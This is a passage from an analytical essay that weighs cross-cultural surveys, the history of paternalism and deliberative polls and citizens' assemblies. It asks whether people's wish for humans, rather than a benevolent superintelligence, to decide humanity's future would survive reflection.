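Most of the evidence so far comes from Americans and Europeans, whose political traditions emphasize self-rule. The wish for self-authorship could be a product of those traditions, but counting the cultures that share it would not show whether it would survive reflection. Every society in history has had human rulers, so even a universal wish could exist because nobody has imagined an alternative. A rare wish could also be one that everyone would come to hold on reflection. For much of history few societies objected to slavery, yet many people now think that anyone who reflected carefully would object to it.

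How widely the wish is shared could still rule out some explanations for it. If people with very different religions and histories all want humanity to decide its own future, Western liberalism is probably not the cause. If only some do, the groups may differ in their values or in their experiences of government.

What people want to control also matters. A woman may let her parents choose her husband, fight for her country's independence, and have no opinion about who should govern the galaxies.

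### Personal choice

The World Values Survey, which has questioned people in dozens of countries since 1981, asks how much "freedom of choice and control" they have over the way their lives turn out. Answers run from 1 for "none at all" to 10 for "a great deal" (Exploring the Problem Space, *Who Feels Free*, 2022). The question measures how much control people think they have, not how much they want. Pitlik and Rode found in *Free to choose* that living in a country with a lot of economic freedom is a major determinant of feeling in control. A farmer who answers 3 because officials can seize the farm may want control more than a banker who answers 9.

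Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper tested the value of choice more directly in 1999. *Indecision Making* describes their experiment, in which a woman showed children in San Francisco's Japantown six piles of word puzzles and six colored markers. Half were Anglo American and half were children of Japanese or Chinese immigrants. A third of the children picked a puzzle and marker, a third used the ones the woman named, and a third were told that their mothers had picked for them. The Anglo American children were most motivated when they chose for themselves. The Asian American children, according to *To increase engagement, offer less*, were most motivated when they thought their mothers had chosen.

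These children still cared who decided. Choices made by their mothers or classmates motivated them, but choices made by the experimenter or by students at another school did not. If the result applies to AI at all, it suggests that people might accept decisions from an AI they felt close to and resent the same decisions from one they regarded as a stranger.

Bao and Lam (2008), in *Who Makes the Choice*, followed this up with Chinese children in Hong Kong and got a different result on average. In one experiment, 58 children worked on a word puzzle that either they or, supposedly, their mothers had picked. Those who chose for themselves rated their motivation at 5.00 out of 6, against 4.32 for the others, and found about 16 words, against 13.5. A similar experiment with 48 children and their teachers gave motivation ratings of 4.96 and 4.00. But in both experiments, choosing made no clear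 difference to the motivation of children who felt especially close to the adult.

Neither experiment strictly replicated Iyengar and Lepper's. Each also compared just two school classes, only one of which got to choose, so some other difference between the classes could explain the result.

Bao and Lam think children can happily accept their mothers' choices without caring less about autonomy. They rely on self-determination theory, a theory in psychology that counts people as autonomous when they endorse what they do, even if someone else suggested it. Chirkov and Ryan (2001) distinguish this kind of autonomy from independence, which means not relying on others. Bao and Lam measured this kind of autonomy in 99 children and found that those with more of it were more motivated, however close they felt to their teacher.

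*Differentiating Autonomy From Individualism and Independence* (Valery Chirkov, Richard Ryan and colleagues, 2003) found that autonomy, in the sense of sincere endorsement, went with well-being across all four cultures in a study of 559 people in South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United States. This is good evidence that autonomy isn't just a Western preference, but it gives self-authorship little support, because people who sincerely approved of everything a trustworthy AI did would be autonomous in this sense even if they decided nothing.

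Another of the study's findings is more helpful to defenders of the wish. Participants seemed to endorse practices that treat people as equals more fully than practices that rank some above others, and a superintelligence that governed everybody would rank above them all.

### A people's control of its own affairs

Studies of personal choice may underestimate how strong the wish is in cultures where people think of themselves mainly as members of a group. Hernandez and Iyengar, in *What Drives Whom*, propose that people in cultures that stress independence are more personally agentic, while people in group-oriented cultures are more "collectively agentic". If so, a girl from a group-oriented culture who is glad to let her mother choose a puzzle for her may grow up to care more than most Americans do about what her group decides together.

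The history of decolonization fits this proposal. In December 1960, the United Nations General Assembly declared that all peoples have a right to self-determination. Eighty-nine countries voted in favor and none voted against. The nine that abstained included the United States, Britain and France, so the strongest support for collective self-rule did not come from the countries best known for individualism.

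But governments cast those votes, and the leaders of new states stood to gain power. Many citizens of those states had suffered under colonial rule and may mainly have wanted better treatment. Wanting one's own people to govern themselves also differs from wanting humanity to decide its future together, and a committed nationalist might object to rule by a world parliament almost as much as to rule by an AI.

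### What people in different countries want from AI

In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people about an imagined AI that did one of six jobs, such as managing a home, improving teamwork or protecting wildlife. Participants rated how important it was for people to control what the AI did and to feel connected to it. They then chose between pairs of descriptions of their ideal AI.

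| | European American | African American | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control (1 to 5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of connection (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| Prefer an AI with autonomy to one with little | 28% | 48% | 76% |
| Prefer an AI that sets the terms of interaction | 20% | 20% | 52% |

The Chinese participants rated control lower than the others did, but still well above the middle of the scale. Cultural group explained only about 5 percent of the variation in the control ratings, compared with 17 percent of the variation in the connection ratings. Participants who wanted connection more tended to want control only slightly less, with a correlation of −0.24 between the two ratings.

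The last row of the table is harder to reconcile with a wish for control. Perhaps participants imagined an assistant that decides when to speak up but still does what the household wants. The Chinese participants were younger and more often male, but the differences remained after Ge and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI. The main limitation here is that running a home or a factory is very different from deciding humanity's future.

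Cultural generalizations can also mislead. Ge and colleagues quote Kohei Ogawa's remark that people in Japan can always see "a deity inside an object", which suggests that they accept machines easily. Yet *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of surveys, mentions Japanese respondents who opposed using AI to raise children or provide personal care.

Larger surveys have found moderate differences on other questions. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) analyzed provisional World Values Survey data from 40,960 people in 24 countries on whether AI is good or bad for humanity. They sorted people into eleven groups by their values, without using their opinions of AI. The share with a favorable opinion ranged from 49.1 to 62.2 percent across the groups, and most of the disagreement was within them. Religious and traditional countries were the most favorable on average,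 even without being very optimistic about science. These results don't show who people think should be in charge. Someone may view AI favorably because they expect humans to keep control of it.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) comes closer to measuring attitudes to human control. It surveyed 9,000 people from nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, about six military uses of AI that varied in lethality and in how much control humans kept. Differences between countries were again moderate, and people who thought AI beneficial were much more supportive of these uses. But people's opinions of military AI may depend on which armies they fear.

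The Collective Intelligence Project asks about authority more directly in its Global Dialogues. In the ninth round, two-thirds of respondents would never let even a more accurate AI set the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6 percent would never let it set a criminal sentence. At least 45 percent of every demographic group agreed that humans should decide because humans are the ones affected. Distrust of AI doesn't obviously explain these answers, since in the project's 2025 surveys 58 percent of people trusted AI chatbots more than elected representatives.

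The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports on an earlier round in August 2025 with about a thousand participants. About eight in ten preferred an AI that asks permission before acting in high-stakes situations, even if that makes it slower. Regions differed more over whom to trust. Participants in Asia had more confidence in AI companies and less in government, while Europeans tended toward the reverse. African and Middle Eastern participants had moderate trust in AI but a strong desire for human oversight. People who agree that humans should stay in control may therefore disagree about which humans should have that control.

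However, most of the project's participants are young internet users, and a student in Nairobi and a student in Seoul may have more in common with each other than with their grandparents. Agreement among the participants is therefore weaker evidence of agreement between cultures than one would expect from the number of countries included.

### Traditions that do not prize mastery

Someone who gives control a low rating may not want humanity to author its future, or may have a different idea of what authorship involves. Religious and philosophical texts can help distinguish these two cases.

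The *Daodejing*, a Chinese classic more than two thousand years old, recommends *wuwei*, or non-forcing: letting things develop without imposing a plan on them. Chapter 29 warns that people who try to take hold of the world and improve it will ruin it. This warning is an equally good reason to distrust a human parliament or an AI with plans for every galaxy. The *Zhuangzi*, another Daoist classic, tells of two emperors who want to repay their kind host, Hundun. He has no openings for seeing, hearing, eating or breathing, so they drill him one a day, and on the seventh day he dies.

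Chapter 17 of the *Daodejing* is more ambiguous. The people barely know that the best ruler exists, and when the work is done they say it came about naturally, through themselves. They are right if the ruler left them alone, but if he secretly arranged everything, they are mistaken, like the person in Yudkowsky's example whose earnings an AI tops up to $1,000,000. Chapter 57 supports the reading that he left them alone, because there the sage does nothing and the people transform themselves. A Daoist could therefore object strongly to AI rule without wanting humanity to direct its own future.

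Trust in providence seems closer to handing over humanity's future, since believers want God to direct history and expect him to do it well. Some have wanted to give up their own will entirely, as the Quietist Miguel de Molinos taught in the seventeenth century, though the Catholic Church condemned his teaching. But believers can say that trusting God differs from handing the future to a machine, because God has a right to govern that no machine could acquire.

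Many religious thinkers leave a large role for people anyway. Thomas Aquinas held that God works through creatures out of goodness, not because he needs help, so that they too have "the dignity of causality". This comes close to saying that making a real difference is good for people even when someone else could do everything without them.

A story in the Talmud, the central collection of Jewish law and commentary, goes further. A group of rabbis disagree with Rabbi Eliezer about whether an oven is ritually pure. A voice from heaven says Eliezer is right, but Rabbi Joshua answers that the law "is not in heaven", and the majority keeps its ruling. God laughs and says his children have defeated him. The rabbis overrule the best possible judge, but they defend this by citing the law he gave them. They claim authority to interpret that law, which is much less than authority over the future of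 the world.

Relational ethics treats relationships, not separate individuals, as fundamental. The Kenyan philosopher John Mbiti expressed one African version as "I am because we are". The Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu thought that each decision should reflect the minority's will too, so he described how Ashanti councils sought consensus. This is a demanding form of collective authorship, and an AI that calculated a fair compromise would bypass the discussion that produces consensus.

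But relationships can include more than humans. Ge and colleagues mention a proposal that people should "make kin" with AI, which is based on Indigenous ideas about connection with all things. Relatives usually have a say in family matters, so humans might then share authorship of the future with AI.

Confucian thought is a harder case for defenders of the wish. Mencius held that some people work with their minds and govern, while others work with their strength and are governed. He also thought that the people's acceptance of a ruler showed Heaven's approval. A wise and kind superintelligence might meet that standard, though Mencius was thinking of human rulers.

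A Daoist, a religious believer and a Confucian could all tell a pollster that human control is unimportant, but only the Confucian might be willing to let an AI govern.

### What a good cross-cultural test would need

Translators of such a survey would have to distinguish having control from being free of interference. In Chinese, *kongzhi* means controlling something, while *zizhu* means being one's own master, and a person could care about the second without wanting much of the first. Even a correct translation may not make the answers comparable across cultures. *The Chinese Classroom Paradox*, for example, reports that Chinese children perceived the same teacher behaviors as less controlling than American children did.

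Shared slogans may hide similar differences. Common Dreams reports that Xi Jinping's 2026 proposal for governing AI includes "meaningful human control". Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes human oversight as a theme of a United Nations meeting on AI. A government can endorse both human control and human oversight and mean control by the state.

Researchers could avoid some of these problems by describing whole situations, such as the alien fleet that never interferes and the AI that plans the next billion years and then switches itself off. People who object only to the fleet want freedom from interference, and people who object only to the AI's plan want control. Asking respondents to choose between such futures would also help because people in some cultures avoid the ends of rating scales.

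The survey should ask separately about a family, a nation and humanity, and vary who makes the decisions: an AI, foreign experts, or respected elders from the respondent's own community. Bao and Lam's results suggest also measuring how close people feel to whoever decides. Interviewers would need to reach people who are rarely online, and ask them to explain the question in their own words and say whether they believed the AI was trustworthy.

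Researchers could then present each group with the best arguments from a tradition that disagrees with it and repeat the questions some months later. If the wish spread in groups where it had been rare, and lasted among people who already had it, that would be better evidence that it survives reflection than finding it in every country at the start.

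## What the decline of paternalism shows about where moral reflection leads

Until someone runs such a survey, the decline of paternalism can serve as a rough substitute. Paternalism means overriding people's choices for their own good. Two centuries ago, husbands controlled their wives' property, doctors decided what patients should know, and empires governed peoples they regarded as immature. Few people in Europe or North America would defend any of this today. If better moral thinking caused the change, further reflection might make people even less willing to let anyone rule them for their own good, including a superintelligence.

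In *On Liberty*, Mill argued that society may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to others. If a man is about to ruin only his own life, his neighbors may plead with him but not compel him. Mill excluded from this protection children, others who still needed looking after, and peoples he called backward. Later reformers have attacked most of these exceptions.

### Patients, disabled people and colonies

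In the 1950s, the New York surgeon Harold Sage asked in a radio series for doctors, "Is the truth a necessity?" According to WNYC's *The Approach to the Cancer Patient and His Family*, he thought the answer depended on the patient's personality, education, age and faith, and that doctors had a duty to protect patients from learning that their cancer would probably kill them.

Most doctors seem to have agreed. *The attitude towards disclosure of bad news to cancer patients* describes Donald Oken's 1961 survey of 219 Chicago physicians, 90 percent of whom said they generally did not tell patients they had cancer. For *Changes in Physicians' Attitudes Toward Telling the Cancer Patient* (1979), Novack, Plumer and colleagues gave the same questionnaire to 699 medical staff at a university hospital. Of the 264 who replied, 97 percent preferred to tell patients. Even if everyone who didn't reply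 opposed telling, about 37 percent of the staff favored it, far more than in Oken's survey.

The change has not reached every country or every patient. *Cancer physicians' attitude towards treatment of the elderly cancer patient* reports a survey in a developed Asian country in which 61 percent of cancer doctors said they would tell a younger patient directly, but only 9 percent would tell an older one. Their most common reason for not telling was that the family didn't want them to.

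The law has changed too. Until 1965, French husbands could stop their wives from taking a job. The Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities' *General comment No. 1 (2014)* notes that many legal systems once denied legal capacity to women, especially when they married. Legal capacity is the power to hold rights and make decisions that the law recognizes. Disabled people are now the group most often denied it, although Article 12 of the UN's 2006 disability convention says that they have it on the same terms as everyone else.

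According to the committee, governments must therefore replace guardians, who decide what is in a disabled person's "best interests," with supporters, who help the person decide. A supporter follows the person's "will and preferences," even if that means letting them take risks and make mistakes. People who have severe difficulty making decisions still have the right to decide. If nobody can find out what someone wants, the supporter must act on the best interpretation of that person's wishes.

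Many governments don't go this far. Canada and Australia declared that they understood the convention to allow substitute decisions in some circumstances. In 2025, the committee was still urging North Korea to abolish guardianship (International Disability Alliance, 2025).

Colonial rule was paternalism toward whole peoples. Mill wrote that "Despotism is a legitimate mode of government in dealing with barbarians," provided that it aimed to improve them and succeeded. In 1919 the Covenant of the League of Nations still gave "advanced nations" the tutelage of peoples it considered unable to stand by themselves. The UN General Assembly's *Declaration on the Granting of Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples* (1960) rejected this reasoning. It states that a people's seeming unreadiness to govern itself "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence." In 1945 about 750 million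 people lived in territories that did not govern themselves, and fewer than 2 million do now.

### Why people rejected their guardians

People may have rejected paternalistic guardians because they valued running their own affairs, or because the guardians did the job badly. Only the first reason would apply to a wise and trustworthy AI.

There is plenty of evidence that guardians did the job badly. In three American polls between 1948 and 1962, at least 60 percent of the public thought doctors should tell cancer patients their diagnosis, but most doctors didn't. Doctors can still misjudge their patients. In a survey reported in *Truth Telling and Treatment Strategies in End-of-Life Care*, 98.1 percent of patients wanted to know even if their illness was terminal, but 14.7 percent of physicians believed such patients wanted only their families to know, or didn't want to know at all.

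Guardians also had their own interests. *Talking to patients about cancer*, an editorial in the medical journal BMJ, observes that what is comfortable for clinicians is not necessarily what patients want. Mill worked for 35 years for the East India Company, which governed much of India and paid its shareholders out of Indian taxes.

The decline of paternalism is by itself only weak evidence that people value self-rule for its own sake, because it would also be likely if they only resented bad guardians. Suppose paternalism had an 80 percent chance of declining under the first explanation and a 70 percent chance under the second. Someone who started out thinking the two equally likely should now give the first a probability of 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.7), or about 53 percent. Cases in which people rejected an honest guardian with good judgment would be much stronger evidence.

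In one such case in medicine, in 1993, English doctors wanted to amputate a man's gangrenous foot and thought he had about a 15 percent chance of surviving without the operation. The man had paranoid schizophrenia and believed he was a great doctor. The High Court ruled that he understood the choice well enough to refuse. He kept his foot and survived, but the ruling didn't depend on his being right about the risk. The committee's view of Article 12 goes further, because it would protect even people who understood less than he did.

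These examples suggest that many people value control over their own lives apart from its results. But people keep that control in both of the matched futures. The colonial cases are closer to the wish for humanity to decide its future, but people gave mixed reasons in them. The 1960 declaration says that all peoples have an inalienable right to complete freedom, but also that colonialism holds back their development. The word "pretext" could also mean either that self-rule matters more than good government or that colonial powers were lying about waiting for their subjects to be ready.

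Manuel Quezon, who led the Philippines before its independence, reportedly said he would rather have a government run like hell by Filipinos than one run like heaven by Americans. He added that Filipinos could always change a bad Filipino government. That is a reason to want a ruler one can dismiss, whereas the first remark alone sounds like a wish for self-rule as an end in itself.

Each explanation for the decline of paternalism therefore has a different implication for AI:

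| Why people rejected their guardians | Clearest example | Would the reason apply to a wise, trustworthy AI? |
|---|---|---|
| The guardians misjudged what people wanted | Doctors and cancer patients | No |
| The guardians served themselves | Colonial governments | No |
| The people were as capable as their guardians | Married women | No |
| The people could not remove their guardians | Colonial governments | Yes, unless people could dismiss the AI |
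| People should run their own affairs even if they do it worse | Disabled people's right to make mistakes | Yes, though mainly for personal decisions |

Mill's argument could support either side. He based it on utility rather than an abstract right to liberty, saying that people gain more by letting one another live as they like than by forcing one another to live well. A superintelligence that knew what was good for everybody might change that calculation. But Mill also thought that a person's way of arranging their life was best because it was their own, and an AI could not provide that by choosing well for them.

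His principle also covers only conduct that mainly affects the person who chooses it. Decisions about the galaxies would affect future generations and perhaps other kinds of minds, so an AI that overruled humans to protect those others would not be acting paternalistically. Mill also warned that "self-government" really means the government of each person by all the rest. Someone who dislikes being ruled for their own good may have as much to fear from a human majority as from an AI.

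### Wards who really are less capable

Wives could easily seem less intelligent than their husbands, even though they were not. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, the philosophers Buchanan and Powell explain how discrimination produces evidence in its own favor. If women receive only basic schooling and do menial work, they have little chance to show what else they can do, so everyday experience seems to confirm that they are less rational. This belief became much harder to hold once women could attend universities and enter the professions.

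No amount of schooling would make humans the equals of a superintelligence. But a similar trap could make the difference look even larger than it was, because people whose ancestors had left every large decision to an AI would have had no practice in governing.

A real difference in ability may not matter if people only need to be capable enough to decide for themselves. The law usually requires only this minimum of adults, so a brilliant accountant has no right to take over a careless neighbor's savings. Mill also set a minimum standard: he thought liberty should begin once people could improve through free and equal discussion. Adults who meet that standard today would still meet it after a more intelligent being appeared.

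A critic can reply that the minimum competence required should depend on the decision. Courts in many countries already ask whether a person can understand a particular choice, so they may find someone able to choose where to live but not to manage a large inheritance. Perhaps ordinary adults are competent to run their own lives but not to decide what to do with billions of galaxies. That would count against self-authorship without undermining the rejection of personal paternalism.

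Children remain the main exception to the rejection of paternalism, and societies have become more protective of them in some ways, by making them go to school and banning child labor. Most adults are glad that somebody overruled them when they were small. So people who reflect on paternalism still accept it in some cases, especially when the guardian knows much better.

But parents are supposed to prepare their children to manage without them. Mill's defense of despotism likewise required the ruler to improve the people until they could guide themselves. An AI that followed Mill's rule would have to teach people to govern and then step down. So even the exception that the United Nations rejected does not support a permanent handoff, unless humans could never learn to govern themselves adequately.

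### Where paternalism has grown

Mill believed that society's power over individuals was increasing, and some forms of paternalism have grown since he wrote. When he published *On Liberty*, an English adult could buy opium from a grocer. The Australian state of Victoria began requiring people to wear seat belts in 1970, and most countries have since done the same. Governments also add fluoride to drinking water and keep many medicines from anyone without a prescription. Some of these rules protect other people too, but their main purpose is to keep people from harming themselves.

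Sarah Conly argues in *Against Autonomy* (2013) that governments should sometimes stop people from making predictable mistakes about how to get what they want, for instance by banning cigarettes. Her view is evidence that careful thought about human error can lead people to accept more paternalism.

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defend a milder kind of paternalism in *Nudge* (2008). A nudge steers people toward an option without forbidding the others or making them much more expensive, as when an employer enrolls workers in a pension plan automatically but lets them opt out. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea found in 2001 that 86 percent of new employees at an American company took part in its plan under automatic enrollment, compared with 49 percent of earlier employees who had to sign up. Thaler and Sunstein argue that nudging is often unavoidable, because an employer has to choose one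 default or the other.

These policies mostly help people reach goals they already have. Drivers want to survive, and most workers want some money when they are old. Thaler and Sunstein say a nudge should make people better off as judged by themselves. Paternalism about means is therefore compatible with Nadia's view that humans should choose the goals and an AI can work out how to achieve them. It is much harder to find a recent trend toward letting governments choose adults' religion, career or spouse.

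Voters can also repeal these laws. After the US Congress stopped penalizing states without motorcycle helmet laws in 1976, about half the states repealed or weakened theirs. A country that makes its citizens wear seat belts is still governing itself, so a defender of self-authorship can consistently support the law.

Nudges are more troubling if an AI designs them. The pension plan let everybody choose, yet the default apparently determined whether they took part for about 37 percent of employees. An AI that set the defaults for a whole society could determine much of its future without forbidding anything. People might not object. Miyata, Tachimori and colleagues (2004), in *Disclosure of cancer diagnosis and prognosis*, surveyed 246 voters in Tokyo about what they would want to know if they had cancer. Of those who wanted to hear the full diagnosis without delay, about 70 percent would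 still leave the matter to the doctor's discretion.

### Moral progress or only change

Growing acceptance of an idea doesn't prove that people have reflected well on it. Buchanan and Powell reserve the term "moral progress in the robust sense" for improvements that come from people's moral capacities, such as moral reasoning and concern for others, or that strengthen those capacities. In 212 the Roman emperor Caracalla gave citizenship to nearly all free men in the empire. If he only wanted more taxpayers and soldiers, this was an improvement but not robust progress.

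Buchanan and Powell count the decline of crude medical paternalism as an example of better moral reasoning, because doctors came to see that they should respect patients' autonomy as well as help them. Novack and colleagues' results make this less certain. Doctors in both surveys said that clinical experience had shaped their policies most, although the policies were opposite. The later doctors were also less willing to let research change their minds. Treatments had improved in the meantime, so telling patients the diagnosis less often meant telling them they would die. Moral reasoning may still have contributed, and Buchanan and Powell require only that it play a significant part.

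They also trust a moral judgment more if people reach it with good information, with protection against bias, and after hearing from those they used to exclude. The rejection of paternalism meets these conditions fairly well. Former colonies voted for the 1960 declaration, and disabled people's organizations took part in the discussions behind the committee's comment. A judgment against rule by a superintelligence would meet them less well, because nobody has lived under a wise one and digital minds have had no say.

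The philosopher Michael Huemer treats agreement between societies as evidence of moral truth. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, he argues that people around the world have been moving toward liberal values for centuries. By liberal values he means the moral equality of persons, respect for individual dignity, and opposition to gratuitous violence and coercion. Attitudes to slavery, torture, women's suffrage and colonialism all changed in this direction. Genetic evolution is too slow to explain this, and Huemer thinks it would be a strange coincidence if each change had a separate cause. He concludes that people are gradually discovering that liberalism is correct.

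In Huemer's account, reformers' moral views are slightly better than those of their contemporaries, and later reformers improve on them further. John Locke defended tolerating other religions but not atheists, whom later generations also came to tolerate. The history of paternalism fits this pattern. Mill defended the liberty of competent adults in "civilized" countries, and later reformers extended similar claims to colonized peoples and disabled people.

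*Explaining historical moral convergence* (Hopster 2019) replies that the changes were not independent. Campaigners borrowed one another's arguments, countries influenced one another, and many societies grew richer and learned from the same world wars. People had long known the moral case against slavery, but campaigns against it succeeded only once wage labor offered a competitive alternative. The Overcoming Bias post *Testing Moral Progress* similarly argues that rising wealth explains changes in values better than the slow discovery of moral truth. If wealth made people reject paternalism, the trend is evidence of what rich people want, which may differ from what they would want after reflection.

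Hopster leaves an important role for reasoning. People try to treat like cases alike, so someone who rejects one form of paternalism comes under pressure to reject others or explain the difference. This could happen even if there were no moral truths. But critics of self-authorship can point to differences in the case of AI, because a trustworthy superintelligence really would know more and have no wish to exploit anyone, while colonial governments only pretended this was true of them.

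If reformers keep removing exceptions, they may eventually object to any guardian that people cannot dismiss, however wise. But they may also stop excluding digital minds from political rights, as earlier reformers stopped excluding women and colonized peoples. None of Huemer's three liberal values is specific to humans. The history of paternalism therefore gives more support to the wish to have no master than to the wish for humans in particular to decide the future.

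## What people conclude about human control of AI after deliberating

Attitudes to paternalism changed over two centuries in which people also grew richer and countries copied one another, so it is hard to tell how much reflection contributed to the change. Deliberative polls, which survey people before and after they learn about a subject and discuss it, cover a much shorter period.

### How the methods work

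In October 2023, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and Meta, which owns Facebook, ran a deliberative poll about chatbots. According to *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024), the polling firm YouGov interviewed about 16,300 adults in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and about 5,500 of them were interested in taking part. The organizers invited about 4,000 of these and kept the other 1,500 or so as a control group, which would answer the same two surveys without deliberating. 1,545 people deliberated, and 1,108 in the control group completed the second survey.

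Before the event, an advisory committee checked briefing materials that gave arguments for and against 38 proposals. Over a weekend, participants discussed the proposals in small groups by video and questioned panels of experts who disagreed with one another. Software moderated the groups by managing the speaking queue, prompting quiet members and intervening when someone was rude. Each participant then answered the survey again.

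A citizens' assembly is usually smaller and lasts longer than a deliberative poll, and its members write recommendations together. For a Belgian assembly on AI in 2024, the organizers sent letters to 16,200 randomly chosen addresses, received 1,170 positive replies, and drew 60 people by lot so that the group roughly matched the population, with extra places for young people. The members met for three weekends and then voted on each of their key messages, all of which passed with only a few abstentions and votes against. A jointly written text shows what most members could accept but, unlike a deliberative poll, doesn't record what each person thinks.

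Both methods provide some of what idealized reflection requires. Participants learn relevant facts, hear objections to their opinions and meet people whose lives differ from their own. Chang and colleagues consider even unchanged opinions informative, because participants kept them after hearing counterarguments.

But a few days of discussion fall far short of full information. After a 2025 forum on AI glasses, 47 percent of participants could answer a question about how AI models learn, and only 13 percent knew what kind of data language models use. In Torges's terms, participants do some learning but very little becoming. They don't live under the arrangements they discuss, and they can leave with opinions that contradict each other.

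### The forums with Meta

Most of the 2023 proposals concerned how chatbots should behave and what data they should use. One was that "Users should be able to control the level of AI chatbot predictability or unpredictability." Support for this proposal rose from 59 to 70 percent in Germany, from 67 to 75 percent in the United States and from 66 to 72 percent in Spain, but it barely rose in Brazil. Over the same weekend, the share of people who thought AI had a positive impact rose in all four countries.

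Some of this increase came from people making up their minds for the first time. In Germany, the share who answered "don't know" fell by 9 percentage points, while opposition stayed at about 12 percent. Other results are clearer evidence that people changed their minds. The share of Americans who would let a chatbot use past conversations without telling the user fell from 44 to 34 percent, and opposition rose from 36 to 52 percent.

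Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) covers an October 2024 forum on AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. Nearly 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey took part, and 1,033 more were in control groups. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that participants had a positive outlook on agents but wanted control over their interactions with them. They were less comfortable with agents that completed tasks without making their actions clear. These results describe what people wanted after deliberating, so they don't establish that deliberation made them want more control.

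The November 2025 forum on AI glasses asked more directly who should decide. Among 319 American participants, agreement that "I should control when AI is processing my environment," with the glasses recording only on command, rose from 72.5 to 85.5 percent (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026). Among those with an opinion, it rose from about 81 to 87 percent. Opposition to glasses that would always watch and decide for themselves what to record rose from 55 to 73 percent.

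The results were similar when the question described a future ten years away in which most people wore such glasses. Support for user control rose from 74 to 83 percent, although some participants expected AI to handle more decisions well by then. Besides privacy, participants' reasons included a worry about losing personal autonomy and the ability to think critically.

Participants also considered who should decide how people may use the glasses. The table gives the percentage who supported each answer before and after deliberating.

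| Who should decide | In public | At work or school | In private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each user | 59 → 68 | 47 → 49 | 70 → 84 |
| The workplace or school | Not asked | 63 → 80 | Not asked |
| Governments | 32 → 39 | 30 → 36 | 15 → 15 |
| Companies | 23 → 24 | 23 → 34 | 15 → 15 |
| The AI assistant on the glasses | 22 → 20 | 16 → 19 | 16 → 16 |

In private settings, the AI was no less popular as a rule-maker than governments or companies. People seem to have objected to anyone else deciding for them, which is a wish to control their own lives. At work and school, 80 percent would let the institution set the rules and only 19 percent would let the AI do so. This is closer to a preference for human institutions over machines, but an employer or school already has a recognized right to make rules, and nobody told participants to assume that the AI was trustworthy. Deliberation strengthened support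 for user control, but it did little to change opinions about letting the AI decide in any of these settings.

A separate forum that month brought together 503 people from the United States and India to discuss AI agents. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, they favored agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They became more open to high-stakes uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user to approve an action before the agent completed it. In the experiments on algorithm aversion, people similarly accepted a forecasting model much more readily once they could adjust it slightly, so a limited form of control may be enough for many people.

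### Assemblies and juries

The Belgian assembly is the most useful of these exercises for separating the wish from distrust of AI, because its organizers measured trust directly. In *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), Belgium's EU Council presidency reports that members' average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5, while their worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8. They still concluded that people should be involved throughout any decision made with AI and should have the last word.

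If participants had wanted human control only because they distrusted AI, greater trust should have weakened their support for it. But the questionnaire didn't ask about human control, so nobody knows whether support for it was even higher at the start. A trust score of 3.8 is also consistent with a lot of distrust.

They believed that humans and AI both make mistakes, but thought humans should make the final decision in medicine because "People can be held accountable." They also feared losing human contact. In war, they could accept a machine's decision if humans controlled the data it used and took responsibility for its mistakes. Accountability is partly a means of preventing and correcting mistakes, so it would matter much less if an AI made hardly any. It would still matter to people who think somebody should have to answer to those a decision affects, even when the decision is right.

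A Swiss assembly took a stronger position in November 2025. After four days of deliberation, its 40 members summed up their view as "AI, good servant, bad master," according to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). They opposed letting AI make decisions in their place and wanted "a relationship of control rather than dependence." They also wanted to protect human ties and critical thinking.

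The slogan could mean either that an AI would rule badly or that people should have no master. Only the second would be an objection to rule by a benevolent superintelligence. In a survey before the assembly, 63 percent of 734 residents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, so fear may explain much of the members' position.

The People's Panel on AI, whose members came from across England, met in the week of the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (Davies, 2023) reports that the panel's first recommendation was a global governing body for AI. This is closer to a wish for humanity to make decisions together than anything in the Meta forums, although people could want such a body only to prevent accidents. *Belgian Citizens' Panel on AI* (Davies, 2024) notes that many of the Belgian assembly's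 messages resemble those of the People's Panel. This agreement makes it less likely that the result was due to one set of speakers.

In 2019, Sabine van der Veer and colleagues asked two British citizens' juries, with 36 people in total in Manchester and Coventry, to weigh an AI's accuracy against its ability to explain its decisions. The jurors preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but gave explanations at least as much weight for recruitment and criminal justice. People who deliberate will therefore give up some understanding for better results when they agree on the goal, as nearly everyone does about surviving a stroke. They are less willing to do so when the decision also involves judging what someone deserves.

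An exercise in the United States suggests that understanding AI also matters to people's general view of it. *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (Collective Intelligence Project, 2023) reports, as one of its main findings, that people want to avoid relying too much on technology "we do not understand." A superintelligence whose reasoning no human could follow would raise this concern even if it governed well.

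### How far to trust the results

Few of the people organizers contact end up deliberating. In Switzerland, organizers sent 7,000 letters and found 177 volunteers who were free for all four days. These volunteers were more educated and less likely to be on the political right than the other people who answered the survey. The organizers corrected for some of this when they drew the final 40, but they couldn't correct for interest in public affairs. People who give up two weekends to discuss AI policy probably care more than most about having a say.

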